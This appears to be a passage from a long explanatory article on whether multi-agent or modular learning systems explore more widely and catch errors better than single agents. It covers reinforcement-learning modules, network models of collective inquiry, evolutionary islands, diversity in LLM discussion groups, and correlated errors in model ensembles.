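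So if the experiment used the formula as printed, the disturbance removed almost all of the monolithic learner's reward for looking after the other needs. The modules withstood the strange reading of 20, which all of them received as an input, but the monolithic learner had to cope with both that reading and a much weaker reward. Training it on the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would have avoided weakening the reward.

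The modular learner also had four networks with different random starting weights. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes different goals as only one of several ways to make modules differ. Modules can also share one goal but use different learning methods or different random starting points. The 2022 comparison included only a single monolithic network, so it could not show how much the separate goals added. A comparison with four networks all trained on the combined reward would have shown this.

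That network was also only one kind of monolithic learner, and it explored only through random moves. A more elaborate one might have done better. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a monolithic agent that had to keep two internal levels in balance continued to explore and forage. The study focused on that design, so it does not show whether monolithic or modular learners explore better.

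The 2022 world was simple as well. Its resources never ran out or moved, and the task divided neatly into four needs with a reward for each. Many tasks give only a total reward. Ballard, Kit and colleagues (2013), in *A Hierarchical Modular Architecture for Embodied Cognition*, consider modules for tasks such as staying in a lane and watching for pedestrians, where the agent sees only the total and has to work out each module's share. It can do this by running a module alongside others whose shares it already knows. If two modules together earn 5 and one is known to contribute 3, the other's share is 2. This requires the combination of active modules to change from time to time.

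Even with known shares, adding up the values ignores some of the ways tasks affect one another. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the separate values for each person or object the agent deals with, but add a learned correction to the total.

### Modules that assume they will be in charge

Q-learning makes a module value each action as if that module alone would choose every later action, but in a modular learner the other modules also influence those choices. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the design in which an arbitrator adds up the action values from separate subagents, and found that Q-learning in the subagents leads to worse behaviour for the whole agent.

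Laroche and colleagues give an example in which the agent never moves. It can stay where it is or go to goal 1 or goal 2, and reaching either goal ends the game. Suppose each goal is worth 10 to its own module and nothing to the other, and γ is 0.9. The first module's value for staying is 0.9 × 10 = 9, calculated as if the agent will go to goal 1 on the next move. The second module's value for staying is also 9, calculated as if the agent will go to goal 2. Staying therefore has a total value of 18, against 10 for either goal. The agent stays, and since the values are the same on the next move, it stays again.

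With two equal goals, this happens whenever the discount factor, γ, is above 0.5. A low discount factor limits the error because the mistaken assumption concerns only later moves. Dulberg's creatures had a discount factor of 0.5 and kept living after reaching one resource, so their success doesn't show that the same rule would work in tasks that need more foresight.

The error can also make a worse option look as good as a better one. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) describes an agent that cares equally about two juices and makes two choices in a row. Going left first is worth at most 3.5 and going right first at most 4.5, but the modules' values add up to 5 for each.

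These figures would arise if the agent could have either 7 units of juice 1 or 3 units of juice 2 after going left. After going right, it could have either 1 unit of juice 1 or 9 units of juice 2, and each unit is worth 0.5. The first module's value for going left is based on getting the 7 units of juice 1, and the second's on getting the 3 units of juice 2, so they add up to 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. The values for going right also add up to 5 (0.5 + 4.5). But the agent can have only one of the two drinks on either side, so it can get at most 3.5 by going left and 4.5 by going right, and should go right.

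Russell and Zimdars fix this by training each module with *Sarsa*, which uses the value of the action the agent will actually take next instead of the action that module values most. They showed that the agent as a whole then learns the best policy. In the example with two goals, if the agent always stayed, both modules would learn that staying brings nothing, and their estimates of its value would fall until going to a goal looked better.

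The remedy has a striking consequence for the comparison with a single learner. Let α be the learning rate, the fraction by which a value moves at each update, and let a* be the action with the highest total value at the next position. Each module then updates its value by

Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(next position, a*)].

Adding these updates over all the modules gives

Q ← (1 − α)Q + α[r + γ × highest total value at the next position],

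which is the Q-learning update for one learner with one total reward. Laroche and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent if every module sees the whole situation and the separate rewards add up to the total. Given the same starting totals and the same random moves, the modular agent behaves exactly like the monolithic one, so dividing its goals adds no exploration at all.

The advantage that Dulberg and colleagues found must therefore come from how their learners depart from these conditions. Their modules used Q-learning instead of Sarsa, had neural networks with separate weights, and received rewards that did not add up to the monolithic learner's reward. The 2022 experiments changed all three at once.

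The training method also affects robustness. In a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, modules trained by Q-learning had learned faster than several single-network learners and reached a better solution. Laroche and colleagues found that these modules became very unstable once the game included some noise. Modules trained on the agent's actual choices scored about as well without noise and also withstood the noise.

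### When priorities change

Sarsa has its own difficulty when the agent's priorities shift. Mahajan and Seymour tested an agent that sometimes prioritised juice 1 and sometimes juice 2. While it pursued juice 2, its values for juice 1 became unreliable, because Sarsa estimated them as if the agent would keep pursuing juice 2. When the priorities switched back, the agent had to relearn them.

They propose *soft Q-learning* instead, which replaces the highest next value with a smoothed average that favours high values and penalises the agent for departing from a default behaviour. Modules trained this way can learn about one reward while the agent pursues another, and they can be combined in a way that is provably optimal for a matching combined reward.

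Mahajan and Seymour tested the method in a world of four rooms with three goals, where the relevant goal changed every 1,000 episodes. Soft Q-learning earned more reward than modules trained by Sarsa, and much more than a learner that stored which places it expected to visit. That learner was by far the slowest to return to a goal it had pursued before. These tests are still small. Mahajan and Seymour describe their task as more complex than some earlier grid worlds because it has walls.

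They also report that ordinary Q-learning modules perform best only if the randomness of their choices falls gradually, and say that Dulberg's group found the same. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding that the length of the random phase made little difference.

### Rewards on different scales

Summing values also fails if one module's rewards are much larger than another's. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by 10, as might happen if different programmers wrote the modules. The rabbit then gave the wolf too much weight and settled at a lower score, even though its modules used Sarsa.

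The proposed solution was an arbitrator that learns which module should choose the action in each situation. It usually lets the wolf module choose when the wolf is near and the food module choose when the wolf is far away. It doesn't use the size of the modules' values, so multiplying one module's rewards made no difference. But the arbitrator needs its own reward, which was 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. The rabbit therefore has a single overall goal again, and a single learner, the arbitrator, decides how to trade food against safety.

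Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more actions, no rule for combining the modules' preferences can ignore their scales and also meet a few other reasonable conditions, such as following a unanimous preference and not letting one module make every decision.

### Separate systems for pleasure and pain

A learner can also have separate modules for reward and punishment rather than for bodily needs, as in grid-world experiments from 2025. The reward module valued a move by the best outcome that could follow it, and the punishment module by the worst. Suppose a corridor leads to a place where one move earns 5 and another loses 8. The reward module values the corridor at 5 and the punishment module values it at −8, so with equal weights the total is −3 and the agent stays away. If a run of good results halves the weight of punishment,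 the total becomes 5 − 4 = 1 and the agent goes in.

The two-system agents did better than single-system ones when the environment changed, because one value could grow while the other shrank. A mood-like mechanism that shifted the balance between the systems also helped them adapt quickly. Some of the benefit may come from keeping a worst-case estimate, which an agent with one goal could also do. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* uses a related design that adds a separate fear-learning system to an ordinary learner that handles both rewards and punishments.

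Mahajan and Seymour applied a similar division to how mice investigate a new object. Their simulated agent has two sets of values, one in which the object starts out neutral and one in which it starts out harmful. The agent weights the two sets by how strongly it believes it is under threat. It approaches, retreats as that belief grows, and later approaches again, as real mice do. With only the second set, it makes fewer visits. The simulation includes no reward for curiosity and was meant to explain animal behaviour, so it does not show that the division helps an agent find better options.

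### One agent that switches modes

An agent can also explore in more varied ways without separate needs. In *When should agents explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) gave a single agent two modes, exploiting and exploring, and studied when it should switch between them. They compared the problem to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who turned a pedal once every few minutes throughout the day would never learn, but an hour of practice might be enough.

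An ε-greedy agent that explores on 1% of its steps has the same problem. It decides independently at each step whether to explore, so it starts a run of three exploratory steps only about once in a million steps. An agent that exploits for 10,000 steps and then explores for 100 spends almost the same share of its time exploring, but it can get much further from its usual behaviour.

The agent can switch on a fixed schedule, at random or in response to surprise. To measure surprise, Pîslar and colleagues compare the value the agent expected k steps ago with what has happened since:

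| V(k steps ago) − discounted rewards since then − γᵏ × V(now) |.

If the agent expected rewards worth 10, has since collected 2, and now expects a further 5 after discounting, the gap is 3. A large gap suggests that the agent doesn't understand its situation, so it starts to explore. The threshold for switching adjusts automatically to keep the average switching rate near a target. A simple learning procedure can choose that target and the length of the exploratory periods by trying a few settings and favouring those that score higher.

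The researchers ran the agent on seven Atari games, three times each. Switching within a game gave better overall scores than deciding at every step, choosing one mode for a whole game, or using only one mode throughout. The amount of exploration alone didn't predict the score, so its timing mattered too. The best timing varied from game to game. Starting in explore mode reliably helped in some games and hurt in others, and the trigger based on surprise clearly beat its blind equivalent only in Frostbite. *An Autonomous Non-monolithic Agent with Multi-mode Exploration based on Options Framework* (Kim, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) went further by letting the agent itself decide when to explore, and this agent outperformed an existing mode-switching method.

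These games are much richer than Dulberg's grid, but the two lines of work used different tasks and baselines, so we can't use their results to rank mode switching against modules. Pîslar and colleagues tested two kinds of explore mode. In one, the agent sought novelty, with a separate reward and separate value estimates, which makes it resemble a learner with two modules that take turns. In the other, it moved at random. Switching improved the overall scores in both versions, including the random one, where the explore mode had no goal of its own.

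## Do groups of separate agents search more widely than one?

In a group, some agents can try unfamiliar options while others use the best one found so far, whereas a single agent has to stop using that option while it explores. This advantage lasts only as long as the group's members behave differently. If they share everything they learn and each takes the option that looks best, they soon all do the same thing.

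### Learning too quickly from one another

James March described an early model of this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). An organisation has 50 members and an official view, which March calls the code. Each of 30 facts has two possible answers, and members start with a random mix of right beliefs, wrong beliefs and blanks. In every period, members who disagree with the code about a fact switch to its answer with a fixed probability. The code also moves towards the majority opinion of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code.

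Organisations whose members learned slowly from the code ended up knowing more. The code can improve only while some members disagree with it and are right. A dissenting belief has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods if members switch with probability 0.1 per period, but only a one in ten billion chance if they switch with probability 0.9. Fast learners soon adopt the code's beliefs, including its errors, and the code can then no longer improve by drawing on theirs. March also found that moderate turnover helps an organisation of fast learners. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to be in the code already.

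David Lazer and Allan Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) applies a similar idea to *rugged* problems, where the effect of one choice depends on the others, so a series of small improvements can end at a mediocre solution. Suppose a problem has two yes-or-no choices. No-no scores 5, no-yes scores 3, yes-no scores 4 and yes-yes scores 9. An agent at no-no that changes one choice at a time is stuck, because either change lowers its score. An agent at no-yes that changes one choice at random has an even chance of reaching yes-yes. But if it sees another agent scoring 5 at no-no, it copies that agent and gets stuck too.

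Lazer and Friedman's agents work on problems with 20 linked choices. Each agent copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour is doing better, and otherwise tries changing one of its own choices. Groups in which information travelled fast did better at first but worse in the long run than groups in which it travelled slowly. Slow communication has no long-run benefit on a problem with a single peak, because small improvements lead to the best solution from any starting point.

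### Zollman's researchers

Lazer and Friedman's agents know exactly how good a solution is once they have tried it. Researchers usually get noisy results, and *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, examines how they should share them. In one example, four medical researchers each work on whichever of two treatments they think is better. They already understand the old treatment, and working on it reveals nothing about the new one. At the start, only two of the researchers, C and D, think the new treatment is better, so only they test it.

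Suppose the new treatment is better but both tests go badly. A bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each bad result multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34 = 1.94 and fall to 1.94 × (2/3)² = 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Belief after hearing both results |
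|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody tests the better one again. The chance of two bad results is 0.4², or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to 0.56, and D would have run another test that might have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers with random initial beliefs. In each round, the researchers test the treatment they favour, see their own and their neighbours' results, and update by Bayes' rule. A run ends in failure when everyone uses the old treatment, or in success when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. Zollman compared a *cycle*, in which each researcher has two neighbours, with a *complete* network, in which everyone sees everything. A *wheel*, a cycle with one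 member connected to everybody, was in between. In 10,000 runs at each group size, the cycle succeeded most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded.

A search through every possible network of three to six researchers found the same pattern. Among networks of six, success rates ranged only from about 80% to 90%, but the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Removing any single link would have split four of the five most reliable networks in two. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in a highly connected network as in a sparse one.

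The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who introduced the model in 1998, had proved a more extreme version. In an infinite line of agents who see only their immediate neighbours, the group is certain to find the better option, given mild conditions on their initial beliefs. Adding a small "royal family" that everyone can see removes the guarantee, because a run of bad luck in the family can mislead everybody.

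Zollman's researchers are greedy, but a single greedy agent would have done even worse in the example with four researchers. The group tested the new treatment because its members disagreed about it. Their initial beliefs average 0.4975, and a single agent with that belief would never have tested it.

Separate agents have less of an advantage over a single agent that explores deliberately. If the four researchers used Thompson sampling, each would choose the new treatment with a probability equal to their current belief in it. Even after they shared both bad results, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them tested it in the next round. Sparse communication therefore makes up for a weakness in how the researchers choose treatments, and a better rule for choosing can do the same without hiding any results.

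### How often does limited contact help?

Zollman reported that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same when the payoffs changed. Zollman's old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with success rates of up to 70% for the better option, groups of 4 to 100 researchers, and batches of 1 to 6,000 trials per researcher per round. They found, however, that the cycle outperformed the complete network only when there were few researchers, their batches were small and the two options were nearly equal. In easier problems, sparse communication just slowed the group down.

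This is because the benefits of isolation outweigh its drawbacks only when misleading evidence is common. If the true success rate is 50.1% and the alternative is 49.9%, nearly half of all batches of 1,000 trials are misleading. If the rates are 55% and 45%, fewer than one batch in a thousand is. Rosenstock and colleagues add that a difficult inquiry can be improved without the drawbacks of reduced communication. In their model, larger batches make the problem easier.

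This objection applies to sparse networks more than to variety in general. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many mechanisms help groups in the same way, by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group moves towards agreement. Sparse networks, noisy messages and people's reluctance to change their minds all do this. Zollman (2010) found that extreme initial beliefs, which take more evidence to overturn, also kept a group of researchers from settling too early. Combining extreme beliefs with a sparse network backfired, because the group could remain divided for too long. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, emphasise that a community also does harm when it fails to agree promptly on a successful theory.

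Variety is useful for another reason if the best option can change. When everyone uses the current best option, nobody can notice that another has become better. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024) models agents who learn quickly through strong links and slowly through weak ones. If the environment changes fast enough, a network with only strong links does little better than random choice in the long run. The best networks have one large, tightly connected community and several small ones that make different choices and pass information to it through weak links. To be robust to a changing environment, the group needs lasting variety, whereas Zollman's researchers need it only until they find the better treatment.

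Contact between agents can also vary over time. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment by Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer in which groups of three people looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups whose members always saw one another's answers had better average results than groups whose members never did, but they explored too little and found the best route less often. Groups whose members saw one another's answers every third round got most of the benefits of both.

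### Islands in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and discards the worst. An early leader's descendants can crowd out every alternative, a problem programmers have long faced. If those descendants double in number every generation, they fill a population of 1,000 in ten generations. A common remedy is to divide the population into *islands* that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange candidates.

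*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that used islands with a language model. FunSearch showed the model a few programs from one island, asked it for an improved version, scored the result automatically and stored it on the same island. Every few hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving island. Each island therefore had several hours to develop its programs before the system compared them with those on other islands.

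Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, and keeps the best program of each of several kinds, so a slow but unusual program can survive alongside a fast conventional one. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Novikov and colleagues showed that the system did worse without evolution, but they didn't compare islands with a single population of the same size, so their results don't show how much the islands contributed.

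AlphaEvolve also shows that a single optimiser can maintain variety by limiting contact between groups of candidates within its search. One program manages all of these groups, or islands, and every candidate is judged by the same score. Like AlphaStar's league, AlphaEvolve keeps its candidates varied during the search and can still produce a single result.

### Language models that write proposals together

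Groups of language models are a harder case, because their members are often copies of one model. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had such groups write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning. In the main experiments, every agent was a copy of DeepSeek-V3, and only the instructions differed. For example, some groups played first-year doctoral students with no senior member, and others played experts from different fields. Each kind of group held 50 separate discussions per topic, each ending in one proposal.

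To measure variety, the researchers used the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many completely different items a set is equivalent to. A program first turns each of the n proposals into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes the similarity of every pair, from 1 for identical proposals to 0 for unrelated ones, and arranges the results in an n × n table. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, gives

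Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

Ten identical proposals have one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0, so their score is 1. Ten unrelated proposals have ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and a score of 10. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more varied, the score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

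A separate copy of DeepSeek-V3 graded 60 proposals from each kind of group on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Members of the group | Vendi score, all topics together | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| A mix of ranks | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without set roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
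| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The judge rated the experts' proposals the most novel, but they were also the least varied set. A proposal can seem original on its own and still resemble those from other groups of experts. In their neuroscience titles, for instance, the experts repeatedly mentioned "multi-scale" models of how connections between brain cells change. The quality scores are less reliable than the diversity scores, because the judge was the same model that wrote the proposals and no human checked its scores.

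Chen and colleagues blame the way the agents interact, above all their deference to authority. In groups with a leader, about 61% of discussions included a contribution that opened by agreeing with or building on an earlier speaker, and fewer than 1% included one that opened with disagreement. But these groups had the second-highest score in the table, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on authority. Their variety within each topic was close to the lowest, at 2.29 compared with 2.76 for students and 2.20 for experts. In leaderless groups of equals, agents posing as senior researchers produced slightly more variety than those posing as juniors.

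Talking seems to lead separate groups with the same instructions to similar conclusions. The groups cannot have become alike by copying, because the 50 discussions on a topic had no contact with one another. Within a discussion, however, the range of ideas widened from round to round.

The finding about group size needs similar care. Variety per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, which sounds like a collapse. These figures are the average score within a topic divided by the number of agents:

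3.09/3 = 1.03 and 3.32/7 = 0.47.

The score rose by about 7%, and most of the fall comes from dividing it by a larger number of agents. There was little reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the group, because a group of seven still wrote only one proposal, while seven agents working separately could have written seven. The result shows that adding participants to a discussion is a poor way to get more varied proposals, but it doesn't show whether seven agents in discussion search more or less widely than one agent that tries seven times.

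Limiting contact between agents had mixed effects. In one format, agents wrote down ideas privately before any discussion. With GPT-5.1, this scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 for the standard discussion, but a format in which every agent saw the whole conversation from the start scored 2.82. With DeepSeek-V3 agents posing as senior researchers, full visibility again scored higher than private writing (3.13 compared with 2.67). For agents posing as students, the format made almost no difference.

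Using different models looked more promising. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 working together as students scored 3.40 within topics, compared with 2.75 for three copies of DeepSeek-V3, and scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics. A smaller test on five topics found a clear gain for experts but none for students. Chen and colleagues did not report the same test with GPT-4o or Claude alone, so some of the gain might come from one model that writes more varied proposals by itself.

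### Choosing whom to consult

Even when the members of a group differ, they benefit only if they consult the right ones. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Choi, Li and colleagues tested whether language models can find out which other agents are worth consulting. In the simplest test, a model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, it saw both helpers' records and a reminder that a helper with few attempts might deserve another try. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds, often the worse one.

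A standard rule called *UCB*, for upper confidence bound, avoided this. It adds a bonus to each helper's success rate and picks the higher total:

success rate + √(log t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that helper. Suppose that after 20 rounds one helper has been right 9 times out of 15 and the other 2 times out of 5. Their totals are 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 and 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17, so the rule tries the second helper again. As n grows, the bonus shrinks and the success rate decides.

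In a version where the two helpers had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen2.5-7B ended up relying on the worse helper in half of its runs. Giving it the UCB formula reduced this to 23%, and giving it the calculated totals reduced it to zero. The model could follow a good exploration rule but did not reliably come up with one or do the arithmetic.

The main experiments involved whole groups. In each round, every agent picked one colleague, read that colleague's answer and revised its own. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each saw one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant. The researchers shuffled the passages for every question, so a colleague who had been useful before was no likelier to be useful again. For GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and Math500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-5 worked with three much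 weaker models. Choi and colleagues compared the agents' own choices with random choices and with MACE, a method that applies a rule like UCB to features such as how much a colleague's answer differs from the agent's own. The table shows the average accuracy of the agents' final answers, as percentages:

| How agents chose colleagues | HotpotQA, first half | HotpotQA, second half | GPQA, first half | GPQA, second half | Math500, first half | Math500, second half |
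|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own judgement | 22.6 | 24.3 | 43.4 | 46.0 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| At random | 27.3 | 23.8 | 47.5 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 31.3 | 26.9 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 64.5 | 68.3 |

In the first half of the questions, the agents' own judgement was worse than random choice on two of the three tests. In the second half, it was slightly better than random choice on all three. MACE did best throughout. On the first half of HotpotQA, removing its exploration bonus cut its accuracy from 31.3% to 21.0%. However, MACE had to learn from an answer key during the first half, and many real groups would not have one.

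In the most striking case of narrow choice, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions on GPQA. But Qwen had answered 35% of the questions correctly before any discussion, compared with 28% and 10% for the other two available models, so GPT-5 may simply have settled on the best one.

How much an agent gains from trying out different colleagues also depends on how different they are. With five copies of one model that all saw the same Math500 problems, MACE reached 47.8% in the first half and the agents' own choices reached 46.9%. An agent has little to learn about colleagues that are nearly interchangeable. In the mixed groups, the problem was each agent's rule for choosing colleagues, and a better rule fixed much of it. Adding more agents that choose just as carelessly would not fix it.

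### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest recent example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Live Science reported in September 2026 (*Why would you ruin your career?*) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. Working in parallel clearly saves time, but the result alone can't show whether the agents searched more widely because they were separate. To test that, OpenAI would have to give the same total computation to one agent, or to 10,000 agents that never exchanged messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 configurations of agents under controlled budgets, but nobody has published such a test for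 this proof.

It is also unclear how widely the agents had to search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. If so, the agents began with a promising direction. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### Number, difference or limited contact?

The earlier example of methods A and B separates these three possible sources of variety. Suppose again that a model picks A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and that only B works on the current problem. Ten copies working alone have a 65% chance of trying B at least once, and a hundred are almost certain to. If the copies read the first answer and follow its method, the chance stays at 10% however many there are. A group with one member that prefers B will probably try it straight away, as long as that member doesn't defer to the others.

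Adding agents therefore helps only if they choose separately, and even then it is a slow way to find rare ideas. If each copy of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a method, 10,000 copies will probably all miss it. A differently trained model might try it at once, so adding one helps most when the existing agents all tend to overlook the same methods. The experiments with mixed models also suggest this, although they are small and leave other explanations open.

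The case for limiting contact between agents is strong in theory when early evidence is misleading or the problem has many local optima. It is weaker for language models, since private writing did not reliably produce more varied proposals than open discussion. The experiment with people suggests that the timing of contact matters as well as the amount.

None of this clearly favours several agents over one. A single agent that starts afresh ten times, without seeing its earlier attempts, has the same 65% chance of trying method B as ten isolated copies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi would count the isolated copies as a single-agent system. One program can also manage separate islands or call several different models. A team adds communication during the search, but unrestricted communication reduces variety in most of these models and experiments.

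## Do several agents correct one another's errors or spread them?

Variety within a group helps little if the group settles on a wrong answer. Whether a group catches its members' errors depends on how often the members are wrong at the same time and how an agent responds when it reads another's mistake.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

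0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The vote is right 89.6% of the time, which removes almost half of a single agent's errors.

Now suppose that on 60% of the questions all three agents always give the same answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same source. That answer is still right 80% of the time, but voting on it adds nothing. Overall accuracy falls to

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.896 ≈ 0.838.

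Adding voters doesn't solve the problem, because even an unlimited number could reach only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, less than three fully independent agents achieve.

Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time. If one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member if it can identify that member.

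### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams each write a program for the same task, and the system uses the output that most programs agree on. Estimates of the gain in reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

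Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

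Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3, but program 20 failed every time program 8 did. A vote among programs 3, 8 and 20 would not have helped, because programs 3 and 20 failed together in 325 tests, more than the 323 for program 8 alone.

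About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot one of the two angles that show it (0 and 180 degrees). Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same parts. They did not blame the specification.

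The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some advocates of the method criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

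AI has made such programs much cheaper to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covered 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and found that groups of three voting programs were on average more reliable than single programs. This average doesn't show whether a group is more reliable than the best single program.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

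*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. They agreed more often if they came from the same company, but also if they were both accurate models from different companies.

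Models also shared errors in more specialised tests. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

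Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct, but people disagreed about many items, so some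 of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Groups of models with the same average error correlation can also differ in how often all their models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measures β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions.

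Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). That is more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. Groups also often fall well short of the score they would get by choosing a correct answer whenever any member has one. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the best model was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one was right 96.7% of the time. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, and the most successful gained less than a tenth of that 4.4-point difference.

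The smallest group consists of two models that check the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

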